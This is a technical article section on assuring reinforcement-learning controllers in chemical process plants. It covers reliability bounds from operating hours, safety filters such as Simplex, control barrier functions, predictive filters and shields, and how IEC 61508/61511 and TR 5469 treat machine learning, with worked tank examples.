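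### What failure-free hours can show

A company might argue that its learned controller has already proved better than 0.1 failures a year by running without trouble. The argument can be checked with a short calculation. If the controller fails dangerously at a constant rate r, the probability of no failures in n hours is e^(−rn). Setting this to 5% gives

r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean record over n hours would be less than 5%.

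| Hours without a failure | Upper bound per hour | Upper bound per year |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (35 days) | 3.6×10⁻³ | 31 |
| 8,760 (1 year) | 3.4×10⁻⁴ | 3 |
| 35,040 (4 years) | 8.6×10⁻⁵ | 0.75 |
| 300,000 (34 years) | 10⁻⁵ | 0.088 |

The 35 days match the first closed-loop run at Yokkaichi. The four-year row is only roughly comparable with that controller's later record because, as Control Global notes, its service has included regular shutdowns. Even four continuous years would not rule out a failure rate more than seven times the usual assumption of 0.1 failures a year. The controller may fail far less often than the usual assumption, but its operating hours alone are not enough to show this.

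Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar result by a Bayesian method. If an observer starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After four failure-free years, the chance of four more is 50%, and the chance of a failure in the next year is 20%. The chance of a failure in the next year falls to 5% only after 19 failure-free years.

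An observer with good prior evidence can conclude more, but much of the confidence then comes from that evidence rather than from the running hours. Such evidence might come from the developer's earlier projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all of n independent projects, the expected probability of success in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful controllers from the same vendor would give 92%, provided the eleventh plant resembles the other ten. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of such similarity for software.

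Pooling operating hours from several plants has the same difficulty. Ten identical controllers on ten identical columns could together reach 300,000 hours in 3.4 years, but in practice each plant trains a model on its own simulator, so the hours come from ten different controllers.

The best-known papers on the limits of testing do not mean that this is hopeless. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated test times of over a million years for a single specimen, but for systems such as flight controls. They call any failure rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ per hour "moderate", and 10⁻⁵ is in the middle of that range. Thirty-four years is too long for a plant to wait, but short enough that faster testing could make a difference.

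A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant can cover 300,000 hours in 12.5 days. Butler and Finelli accept that very slow systems can be tested this way, but warn that someone must also judge whether each output was correct. That is easy for the vessel, because the simulated pressure either reaches 16 bar or doesn't. However, the resulting bound applies only to the simulated vessel. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases to be statistically representative of real use, and knew of no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

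### What the calculation takes for granted

The 3/n bound assumes that conditions stay constant. Four years contain 35,040 hours but only four winters. If the controller fails only when cold weather coincides with unusual feed, and this happens once in ten years on average, there is a 67% chance that it will not happen in four years. Consecutive hours on a steady column also resemble each other, so they are not independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to make cautious claims when test results may depend on each other. It finds that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, but an assessor cannot take that for granted.

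The bound also holds only if the model stays unchanged. A retrained network may perform better on average but worse in one rare condition. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a software fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards restores confidence. On a strict view, each retraining resets the count to zero, so a plant that retrains its controller every year will never get beyond the second row of the table.

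A less strict approach comes from research on self-driving cars. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines evidence from before and after a change, such as from winter to summer driving, when an assessor has reason to believe the new conditions are no worse than the old. This could suit a learned controller that moves to a similar feedstock. It is harder to justify after retraining, because it relies on the belief that the new network is no worse, which the plant still needs to establish.

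Finally, somebody has to notice and record every failure. At Buncefield, the defect log omitted the 14 gauge failures, so anyone relying on it would have counted 102 days without a failure. The operations manager did not know how frequent the failures were.

Even a complete list of failures may lack the necessary detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study software that decides whether to block a car's planned move. Records that do not distinguish needless interventions from missed dangers can lead even a cautious assessor to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A plant log that contains only "operator switched off AI" has the same defect, because the controller may have been about to cause a trip or the operator may have misread a harmless valve move. Engineers can replay the moments before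 the takeover in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without it, but the estimate depends on the simulator.

Zero failures is the easiest case to analyse but not necessarily the most likely. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that earlier cautious Bayesian methods dealt with systems such as nuclear protection, which assessors expected not to fail in testing, whereas AI systems do fail in operation. One failure in n hours raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 54 years of operation instead of 34.

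### When steadier control reduces demands

A learned controller can also make a plant safer by keeping the process steadier. If the pressure varies randomly around its setpoint in a bell curve, the frequency with which it reaches a limit is roughly proportional to

e^(−D²/2σ²)

where D is the distance from the setpoint to the limit and σ is the standard deviation of the pressure. Suppose D is 4 bar and σ is 1 bar. A controller that halves σ makes random excursions to the limit practically disappear.

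Companies often make money from APC by using the steadier control to move the setpoint closer to a profitable limit. If the company moves it to 2 bar from the limit, excursions become as frequent as they were originally. At 1.5 bar, they are about 33 times as frequent. The safety benefit therefore depends on how much of the margin the company keeps. The bell curve also leaves out equipment failures, such as the outlet valve sticking shut, which can happen even if the controller holds the vessel at exactly 12 bar.

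The published record from Yokkaichi supports the case for steadier control only indirectly, since it includes no trip counts. Even with counts from before and after the change, a comparison could take years. A process that used to have one demand every two years must run for six years without one before the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. If it used to have one every ten years, it must run for 30.

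Alarms and smaller excursions give an earlier indication. If the pressure used to pass 14 bar once a month, three months without an alarm would be good evidence of improvement at that level, though the plant should wait a full year to cover all the seasons. The improvement may not extend to 16 bar, because a learned controller might prevent the many small excursions covered in its training but handle a rare large one worse than the old loop did. Engineers should therefore compare the peak pressure and cause of each upset, as well as the number of alarms.

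Operating data can show that the assumed demand rate is too low much sooner than they can confirm it. If the hazard team assumed one demand in ten years, the chance of two in the first year is about 0.5%. If the trip does act twice in that year, the plant should put the controller in fallback and redo the risk calculation with a higher demand rate, even if the SIF worked both times.

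## Limiting what the learned controller may do

Engineers can also reduce demands with a safety filter, which is software that checks each command from the learned controller before it reaches the valve. The filter changes or refuses commands that would take the process out of a permitted region and passes on the rest. The simplest filter is a fixed limit in the DCS, and the most elaborate simulates each command's effect on the process before accepting it.

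Training a controller to respect limits does not replace this check. The standard method keeps the average penalty for violations below a threshold. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that this gives only a statistical guarantee, so a controller can meet the threshold and still sometimes exceed the maximum temperature.

A simple tank example makes the filters easier to compare. The tank has a cross-section of 2 m², and liquid flows out at 0.5 m³/min. The learned controller sets the inflow, and the level should stay at or below 4.0 m. With an inflow of q m³/min, the level rises by (q − 0.5)/2 metres per minute. The inlet can pass at most 1.0 m³/min, which raises the level by 0.25 m/min, so the level can rise from 3.5 m to the limit in two minutes.

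### Clamps and rate limits

A clamp keeps a command within a fixed range. If an engineer clamps the inflow at 0.5 m³/min, the level cannot rise while the outlet is working. This clamp doesn't use a level reading, so it still works if the level transmitter is faulty. But it also prevents the tank from refilling once the level has dropped. A clamp at 1.0 m³/min lets the tank refill but also lets the level exceed 4.0 m. The right maximum depends on the level, so no fixed maximum works.

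A rate limit restricts how fast a command may change. As with the smaller vessel's valves, this gains time but doesn't limit the command's final value. If the inflow may change by at most 0.05 m³/min each minute, the controller can still raise it from 0.5 to 1.0 m³/min in ten minutes.

### The Simplex design

In the Simplex design, a simple controller takes over when the complex one comes too close to a limit. Crenshaw's 2008 dissertation traces the idea to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, who chaired the dissertation committee. In Sha's example, a fast, complicated program sorts a list and a short program checks the result. If the result is wrong, a slow but proven method sorts the list again.

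A valve command is hard to check when it is issued because any harm comes later. A Simplex controller therefore has three parts: an advanced controller, a baseline controller, and a decision module that determines whether the baseline could still keep the process safe if it took over at the next check. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) presents this as an architecture for process control in which engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module beforehand, but do not need to certify the advanced controller.

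The tank's baseline controller could simply close the inlet. If the decision module checks the level once a minute and the valve takes another minute to close, the level could rise by 0.5 m in those two minutes, so the module has to switch to the baseline controller at 3.5 m.

Researchers disagree on how much to demand of the backup controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about whether the backup is safe or verified. The first seems right for a process plant, because a conventional controller isn't automatically safe. As the section on safe states showed, a PID loop that takes over with the outlet almost closed may act too slowly to prevent a trip.

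*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a traditional Simplex design in which the baseline controller stays in control permanently once it takes over from the advanced controller. The paper's version can return control automatically and retrain the advanced controller on the commands that caused the switch. This approach suits the ground rover used in the paper's tests better than a chemical plant, where each retraining produces a controller that nobody has assessed.

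*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to learned controllers and describes it as separating capability from authority. The learned controller proposes actions, but it can affect the plant only while the run-time checks allow it. Simplex grants or withdraws that authority as a whole, so at 3.5 m the module switches even if the learned controller was about to reduce the inflow. The plant then loses the benefit of the better controller until that controller returns to service.

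### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. Engineers describe the permitted region by a function h of the process state x, so that

h(x) ≥ 0

inside the region and h is negative outside it. For the tank, h is 4.0 minus the level, which is the remaining margin in metres. The filter then accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The constant α sets how fast it may shrink. If the process starts with h at or above zero and every command meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

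When a proposed command u₀ breaks the condition, the filter looks for the nearest command u that meets it. For a process that follows dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, it solves

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side of the constraint is dh/dt written out. If this is the only constraint on u, an exact formula gives the solution. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to avoid running an optimization at every step.

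For the tank, let α be 0.1 per minute. At 3.5 m the margin is 0.5 m, and the condition becomes

−(q − 0.5)/2 ≥ −0.1 × 0.5

which gives q ≤ 0.6. If the learned controller proposes 1.0 m³/min, the filter sends 0.6. At other levels the maximum is 0.5 + 0.2h:

| Level | Margin h | Highest permitted inflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 2.5 m | 1.0 m³/min |
| 3.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.7 m³/min |
| 3.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.6 m³/min |
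| 3.9 m | 0.1 m | 0.52 m³/min |
| 4.0 m | 0 | 0.5 m³/min |

With the filter, the tank takes 16 minutes to fill from 1.5 to 3.5 m, compared with 8 minutes at full inflow. A larger α would allow faster filling, but the level would approach the limit more steeply.

The filter must also run often enough. If it ran only every 15 minutes, an inflow of 0.6 would raise the level by 0.75 m, to 4.25 m, before the next check. In the analysis by Yang and colleagues, α multiplied by the time between checks must not exceed 1, so the checks here can be at most ten minutes apart. A DCS that runs the filter every second is well within that limit.

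With more than one valve, engineers need to consider how the filter measures "nearest". If the controller also sets the outflow, and at 3.5 m it proposes an inflow of 1.0 and an outflow of 0.5, the nearest permitted pair is 0.8 and 0.7. This change protects the tank but sends 40% more liquid to the next unit, and the filter may not include that unit's limits. Engineers can weight the valves differently or add those limits to the filter.

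### Wrong readings and wrong models

Everything so far assumes that the filter receives the correct level. Suppose the transmitter reads 0.4 m low. When the tank is really at 3.5 m, the filter receives 3.1 m and permits 0.68 m³/min. If the controller keeps requesting the maximum permitted flow, the displayed level approaches 4.0 m while the true level approaches 4.4 m, even though the filter is working as designed.

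An independent trip at 4.3 m, with its own transmitter, closes the inlet after about 22 minutes. By then the level is rising by only a centimetre a minute, so the trip has plenty of time. A trip that used the filter's transmitter would never act, since that transmitter never reads above 4.0 m.

An error in the model can be just as harmful, even with a perfect level reading. Suppose dirt in the outlet cuts the outflow to 0.3 m³/min and the filter still assumes 0.5. At 4.0 m it permits an inflow of 0.5, so the level keeps rising. Above the limit it cuts the inflow further, but the level settles only at 5.0 m, where the permitted inflow has fallen to 0.3. In general the level settles above the limit by

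(error in outflow)/(area × α) = 0.2/(2 × 0.1) = 1.0 m

Raising α to 0.5 would reduce the excess to 0.2 m, so the smaller α, which looks more cautious, is worse here.

The usual remedy is to assume the worst possible outflow. If the filter assumes a completely blocked outlet, it permits an inflow of only 0.2h. With the real outflow at 0.5, the tank can then never settle above 1.5 m, so most of its capacity goes unused. Measuring the outflow is better, but the filter then depends on another transmitter.

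A different problem is that a slow valve may not close in time. Suppose the inlet valve can lower the inflow by only 0.1 m³/min each minute, and 1.0 m³/min is flowing in at a level of 3.6 m. The margin is 0.4 m, so the tank counts as safe. But even if the controller starts closing the valve at once, the next four minutes at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 m³/min take the level to 4.1 m. With this valve, h = 4.0 minus the level isn't a valid barrier function, because in some states where h is positive, the controller can't keep the level from passing 4.0 m. A valid function would also subtract the rise that the closing valve cannot prevent.

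A valid barrier function h was easy to find for a tank, but finding one can be very hard for a reactor with heat release, cooling limits and several valves. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls finding a valid h under limited inputs the main challenge, and using it simple by comparison. One approach is to learn h. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train networks for both the process model and the barrier function. The resulting safety is only probabilistic, and a hazard team would have two more networks to assess.

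### Predictive filters

A predictive filter avoids the need for an explicit barrier function over the whole operating range. It accepts a command only if it can find a safe continuation. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) sets out the procedure:

1. The filter searches for a plan that begins with the proposed command, or one as close to it as possible. The plan must respect all limits and end in a terminal set, a region where a simple controller can keep the process safe indefinitely.
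2. If such a plan exists, the filter sends its first command to the plant and repeats the search at the next step.
3. If none exists, the filter heads for the terminal set over the steps that remain of the last successful plan.
4. When those steps run out, the simple controller takes over.

In the tank with the slow valve, the level is again 3.5 m, and the controller proposes an inflow of 1.0 m³/min for the next minute. Even if the inflow were then reduced as fast as possible, the level would reach 4.25 m, so the filter cuts the proposed inflow to 0.9 m³/min. The level then rises to 3.70, 3.85, 3.95 and 4.00 m as the inflow drops step by step, and stays there. The filter is less restrictive than the barrier function, which allowed 0.6 m³/min, and it accounts for the slow valve.

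The terminal set matters because a process can stay within its limits for six hours, the period that Alhazmi's checking software simulated, and still end in a state from which no later command can keep it within those limits.

The plan in the tank example uses the whole margin, so a small error makes it fail. If the outflow drops to 0.45 m³/min during the first minute, the level reaches 3.725 m instead of 3.70 m. Even the fastest reduction then ends at 4.025 m, so the optimization has no solution, which engineers call a loss of feasibility. The 2018 method reduces this risk by including an allowance for uncertainty in the plan, which works if the real error stays within the allowance.

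Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. They add a second optimization with soft limits, which it may exceed at a penalty. This second optimization always has a solution and guides the process back to where the original filter works. The method is useful for recovery, but on the tank it would begin after the level was certain to pass 4.0 m, so the trip point has to be high enough to leave room for the recovery.

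The allowance for model error is also hard to choose. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone with a predictive filter. The largest model error they measured was about two and a half times the error they set the filter to allow for. They left out the outliers, because including them would have made the filter more conservative, and softened the limits so that the optimization always had a solution. These choices are sensible for a laboratory drone, but in a process plant the outliers may be the upsets that the filter is meant to handle.

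Predictive filters need more computing than barrier functions. Chemical processes are usually slow enough to allow for this, but engineers still have to specify what the filter sends if the calculation doesn't finish in time.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

A shield works with a finite list of states and actions. Engineers could divide the tank's level into 40 bands of 10 cm and the inflow into 11 settings, then calculate the risk of exceeding the limit for each of the 440 pairs. During training, the shield limits the learner to settings whose risk is acceptable at the current level.

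*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields in this way for small simulated worlds. In one, where an agent has to avoid slipping into lava, shielded agents with permitted risks of 0.01 and 0.001 learned early to earn high rewards and had few violations. An agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but violated the limit throughout training. A good production record is therefore weak evidence that a controller has learned to be safe.

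A shield can also intervene after the controller has chosen an action. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the shield replaces an action that has not been verified as safe with a fallback action that has been proven safe. The safety guarantee holds if the process starts in a state the shield covers and the process model is correct. The fallback action may still perform poorly.

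*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes a shield for uncertain readings. It takes a set of possible states instead of a single state and returns a set of permitted actions. If the tank's level could be anywhere from 3.4 to 3.9 m, a cautious shield would permit only an inflow that is safe at 3.9 m. The shield would not help with a transmitter that reads 0.4 m low if the calibration data contained no such fault.

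The number of states limits what a shield can cover. If five reactor variables are each divided into 40 bands, there are about 100 million possible states, and pairing each state with 11 possible control settings gives more than a billion combinations. Shields therefore suit decisions between a few options, such as which pump to start, better than continuous control of a whole unit.

### Results on simulated plants

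Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, tested a limit built into the structure of the control system rather than imposed by a filter, using a simulated industrial reactor that makes polymer in batches. In one version, a network directly set the feed and the two cooling-water temperatures. In the other, it could only choose 14 parameters of an existing operating recipe, such as the temperature setpoint and the PID constants in each phase, and PID loops handled the rest of the control.

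Of the 288 direct controllers trained, only 58 finished all 50 test batches in the time allowed. The best of these broke a limit in 1.54% of the observed states and was slower than a fixed recipe. The controllers confined to the recipe broke no limits and finished a batch more than an hour faster, on average, than the fixed recipe. Model predictive control (MPC) with an exact model was the fastest.

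Limiting the network to the recipe improved safety and speed. The evidence for safety is modest, since 50 batches without a violation show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of batches would have one. The recipe also did not check any command, so a bad combination of permitted parameters could still reach the reactor.

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) describe software that stress-tests a trained controller on a simulator before it enters service, then approves it, rejects it or abstains. If the software abstains, the plant uses PID or MPC. They tried this on the Tennessee Eastman process and on a model of a paper machine, and counted a controller as unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of the scenarios that represented expected operation.

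| | Tennessee Eastman | Paper machine |
|---|---|---|
| Approved controllers that were unsafe | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| Controllers that got a definite decision | 87.2% | 89.8% |

Across both processes, 4.4% of approved controllers were unsafe, about half the 8.6% rate for the best competing method in the main comparison. The rate rose to 7.2% when real conditions differed from the assumed ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% rate to 9.2%.

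An error rate of one in twenty under ideal conditions is useful for screening, but it is far from enough for a safety case. "Failure" here is a score that combines violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time, so a failure need not be dangerous. By the same measure, ordinary robust MPC had an error rate of 11.2%, although Jang and colleagues use a version of it with tighter limits as the fallback. Under Simplex, an engineer would have to verify that fallback first.

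### Controllers that lean on the filter

Neither of these plant studies put a filter between the network and the valves during operation. Experiments with robots did use a filter, and they showed that a controller trained with one can come to depend on it. Yang and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, with a maximum score of 250.

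| Task | Training | With filter | Without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Filter only | 98.8% success | 38.7% |
| Navigation | Filter and a penalty for unsafe proposals | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Navigation | Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Drone | Filter and a small penalty for corrections | 212.6 points | 11.2 |
| Drone | Filter and a penalty 100 times larger | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Drone | Neither | 200.2 | 222.1 |

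The navigation agent trained only with a filter did worse once the filter was removed than an agent that had never had one. The tank example shows why. At 3.5 m the filter reduces proposals of 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 m³/min to 0.6, so all three earn the same reward and training does not favour 0.7. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so that 1.0 earns a larger penalty than 0.7.

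The penalty restores much of the performance but does not guarantee that a controller will stay within its limits. All the drone controllers broke limits when they flew without the filter, even those with the largest penalties.

Training without the filter and adding it later also has drawbacks. In the last row of the table, the filter lowered the drone's score by about 10%. A controller trained without the filter may also keep sending commands that the filter has to correct, so the command oscillates, which on a plant would wear out the valve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce the performance that training can eventually reach. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes using the same filter in training and in service as critical. Plant operators who later change α or the limit should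 therefore test the controller again, even if the network's weights are the same.

Suppose a controller has learned to command 1.0 m³/min whenever the tank level is below its limit, relying on the filter to correct the command. If the filter software fails and lets commands through unchanged, the level rises from 3.5 m to the trip point at 4.3 m in a little over three minutes. Every such failure places a demand on the trip. The DCS should therefore block the learned controller and start a fallback when the filter stops running. Engineers should also record every correction and run the controller in a simulator with the filter off to find out how much the controller relies on the filter.

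### The credit for a filter in the BPCS

If the filter runs in the DCS, a hazard team may claim a risk reduction factor of no more than ten for it, the cap for any BPCS layer. This holds however good the mathematics is, because the proof of a barrier function covers only an ideal calculation, while the cap concerns the equipment and the people who maintain it. For example, an engineer can edit the filter's limit by mistake or leave the filter disabled after a test.

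According to Kenexis, the plant must also meet several conditions to claim the factor of ten. It has to document and test the function, secure it against tampering, put it under change control, and show that it is specific to the hazard and independent of the cause. Independence is the hardest condition for a filter to meet. Marszal's rule of thumb is that two functions in a DCS may share the processor but should have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and final devices, but a filter normally uses the same level transmitter as the learned controller and always acts through the same valve.

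The claim therefore depends on the cause:

| Cause of the high level | What the filter does | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| The network asks for too much inflow | Corrects the command | Up to 10, if it is independent enough |
| The shared transmitter reads low | Permits too much inflow | None |
| The inlet valve sticks open | Sends a correct command to a valve that cannot move | None |
| The outlet pipe blocks | Helps only if it measures the outflow | Up to 10 if it does, otherwise none |

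The filter also counts towards the limit on BPCS layers described earlier. That limit depends on what started the event. The usual example, from Kenexis, is a fired heater, where liquid flows through tubes in a firebox and the tubes can overheat and burst if the flow stops. Many plants have the DCS cut the burner to a minimum flame when the flow drops, which avoids a full shutdown and a slow restart. The DCS also raises an alarm if the tubes get too hot. The team may claim both the minimum flame and the alarm as layers if a pump failure stops the flow, but only one of them if the flow control loop itself failed.

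A learned controller that commands too much inflow is like the failed control loop, so the team can credit either the filter or the operator's response to a DCS alarm, but not both. Adding a filter to a tank that already has a credited alarm may therefore leave the calculated risk unchanged, although the tank is probably safer.

The team could instead treat the controller and its filter as one control loop with a low failure rate, but it still could not claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour. It would also have to avoid counting the filter twice, once in the failure rate and again as a protection layer.

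A filter that cuts demands on the trip by a factor of ten may not be enough if the controller often relies on it. If the network would take the level past the trip point once a month and the filter fails to correct one such command in ten, there will be 1.2 demands a year on the trip. These demands alone put the SIF into high-demand mode.

### Building the filter into the SIS

If a company claims a risk reduction factor of more than ten for the BPCS, clause 9.3.3 requires it to design and manage the BPCS to IEC 61511, which is rarely practical for a whole DCS. The company can instead move the filter into the SIS. The learned controller stays in the DCS and sends its request to the safety logic solver, which calculates the permitted inflow and limits the valve. The controller then needs no SIL, as long as no request can make the filter permit an unsafe flow.

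Several things would have to change:

- The filter needs its own level transmitter, and an outflow transmitter if it doesn't assume a fixed worst case. It also needs a valve, or a limiting device on the valve, that the DCS cannot override.
- The safety requirements specification has to state the permitted region, the assumed outflow and valve speed, and what happens when a transmitter or the link to the DCS fails. Closing the inlet would be a natural choice for the tank.
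- A filter that corrects commands every day works in high-demand or continuous mode. Its target is therefore a rate of dangerous failures rather than a PFDavg.
- Changing α, the limit or the assumed outflow becomes a modification of the SIS. Retraining the network does not, though the hazard team still has to review its effect on demands.

The tank's barrier rule could meet these conditions. The logic solver only has to calculate 0.5 + 0.2 × (4.0 − level) and send the lower of that value and the request. Engineers can write this with ordinary function blocks and test it over the whole range of levels. A predictive filter is a much harder case because it solves an optimization at every step, and the time this takes can vary. The code would probably need a general-purpose language, which would make Part 3 of IEC 61508 apply. An assessor would also have to accept the process model as part of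 the safety function.

A filter in the SIS would still not be independent of a trip that uses the same transmitter or logic solver, so the team could not simply multiply their risk reductions. For the tank, it is probably better to keep the filter in the DCS, where it reduces demands on the trip and engineers can adjust it easily, and to put only the trip at 4.3 m in the SIS.

That division fails where the trip works only because of the limit, as with the cap on the smaller vessel's inlet opening. Such a cap needs the same integrity as the trip. A mechanical stop can provide that integrity, unlike a limit set in the DCS.

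## Machine learning inside the safety function

A learned component can also be part of a SIF, where it might sense the hazard, decide whether to trip, or supply one of several votes. The vessel's high-pressure trip doesn't need a learned component, because a transmitter measures the pressure directly. A gas leak from a flange on the outlet pipe is harder to detect, because the pressure hardly changes and a fixed gas detector responds only if the wind carries gas to it.

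Suppose the plant installs an infrared camera that can show escaping gas, and a neural network that estimates the leak rate from the images. If the estimate reaches 0.1 kg per second, fixed logic closes the inlet valve to limit how much gas escapes. As before, the figures are invented.

### Why the standards fit a learned component poorly

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 start from a written specification. Under the checklist of CASS (2023), a British scheme for assessing safety-related systems, each software safety requirement has to be precise, unambiguous and testable on its own, and an assessor should be able to trace any piece of code back to a requirement. This is easy for the pressure trip, because the requirement is "close the inlet at 16 bar" and one comparison in the program implements it.

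Engineers can write a testable requirement for the camera too, such as "detect any leak of 0.1 kg per second within 20 metres". But it does not describe what a leak looks like in rain, against a hot pipe or beside a steam vent, and no particular part of the network handles any of these cases. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged adoption of the technical report TR 5469 that ISO and IEC published in January 2024, explains that in machine learning the choice of training data replaces the specification. If the developers had no images of leaks beside a steam vent, a reviewer could not find that gap by reading the requirement.

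Corrections to a neural network are also hard to isolate. In ordinary safety software, engineers can add a safeguard against one hazard and check it separately. But retraining a leak-detection network on foggy images may change every weight, and the network may then start to miss leaks in bright sunlight.

The network's failures are systematic, like those of all software. If it misses a leak in certain conditions, it will miss the same leak in those conditions every time. Suppose it misses every leak in fog, and there is fog 2% of the time. If leaks are equally likely in all weather and the hardware is as reliable as that of the pressure trip, then

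PFDavg ≈ 0.0088 + 0.02 = 0.029

which is in the SIL 1 band. If cold, damp nights also loosen flanges, so that a tenth of all leaks happen in fog, the sum is 0.109 and the function does not even reach SIL 1. Technicians who release test gas on clear days will find nothing wrong, however often they test. A second camera with the same network will miss the same leaks.

The failure probability can also change while the weights stay the same. TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of drift. In data drift the inputs change, for instance with the seasons or after someone fits a different sensor. In concept drift the correct answer to the same input changes. For example, if the plant switches to a gas that absorbs less infrared, an equally faint plume in the image comes from a larger leak. Even a small drift can matter, because the camera function just stays within SIL 2 at a miss rate of 0.1% but not at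 0.2%. Telling these two rates apart would take thousands of test releases.

Following IEC 61511 does not avoid these difficulties, because the standard requires safety software written in a general-purpose language to comply with Part 3 of IEC 61508.

### What the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 rules out

Many engineers believe that Part 3 of IEC 61508 forbids AI above SIL 1. Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, conclude that it practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, writes that the current edition does not permit AI at all.

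The belief comes from one row in a table of software architecture techniques. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the usual summary that AI is neither recommended nor advised against at SIL 1 and is "not recommended" at any higher level.

However, TR 5469 gives the technique's full name as "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The rows around it also describe ways of coping with faults, such as retrying a failed operation or continuing with reduced functions. The row therefore appears to concern software that uses AI to correct a fault and keep running. On the vessel, that might be a program that detects a failed pressure transmitter and substitutes an estimate based on the gas flows. A network whose normal task is to find leaks is different, and the row does not mention it.

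Even for fault correction, the row is not a ban. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, and that developers who use it anyway should justify their choice. Part 7 of the standard, in a passage that Analog Devices quotes, is favourable to AI that supports supervisory actions in diverse channels.

None of this makes a learned leak detector acceptable. Lundteigen also lists four properties that Part 3 expects of safety software and that are hard to achieve with AI: a correct specification, freedom from built-in design faults, simplicity, and predictable behaviour. A developer has to show these whatever the row on fault correction covers, and they are a much better reason for caution than that row. *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to the railway software standard, refers to a table entry called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which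 is broader than any entry in IEC 61508.

The third edition will probably change the wording. TR 5469 notes that the row on AI fault correction is under review, as is the next row, on software that reconfigures itself while running. The third edition treats AI as a class of software technology, and its Part 1 leaves detailed rules to outside guidance. The 2010 text applies until the third edition is published.

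### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by their effect on the safety function:

| Level | Where the AI is | Example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The network determines whether to trip on a leak |
| A2 | In the safety system, without automatic decisions | A network looks for signs of a drifting SIS transmitter and alerts technicians |
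| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool drafts the trip logic, which then runs without AI |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that does not decide automatically | An AI tool drafts a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the pressure reaches 16 bar |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on an office computer forecasts gas prices |

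TR 5469's example of Level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate, so the level includes the learned controllers in the earlier sections, even those behind a data diode.

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can build and review a component under the existing safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction. In Class III, nobody knows of suitable methods. One component can span several classes. The software library that does a network's arithmetic may be in Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be in Class II or III.

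The report states that, when it was published, no suitable set of properties and methods was known for Class III technology at levels A1 to C. At these levels, its example table also allows only offline learning, which ends before the component enters service, so a controller that keeps learning on the running plant would not fit level C. Neither the table nor the rest of the report is binding, but the restriction is sensible because test evidence applies to the weights that engineers tested.

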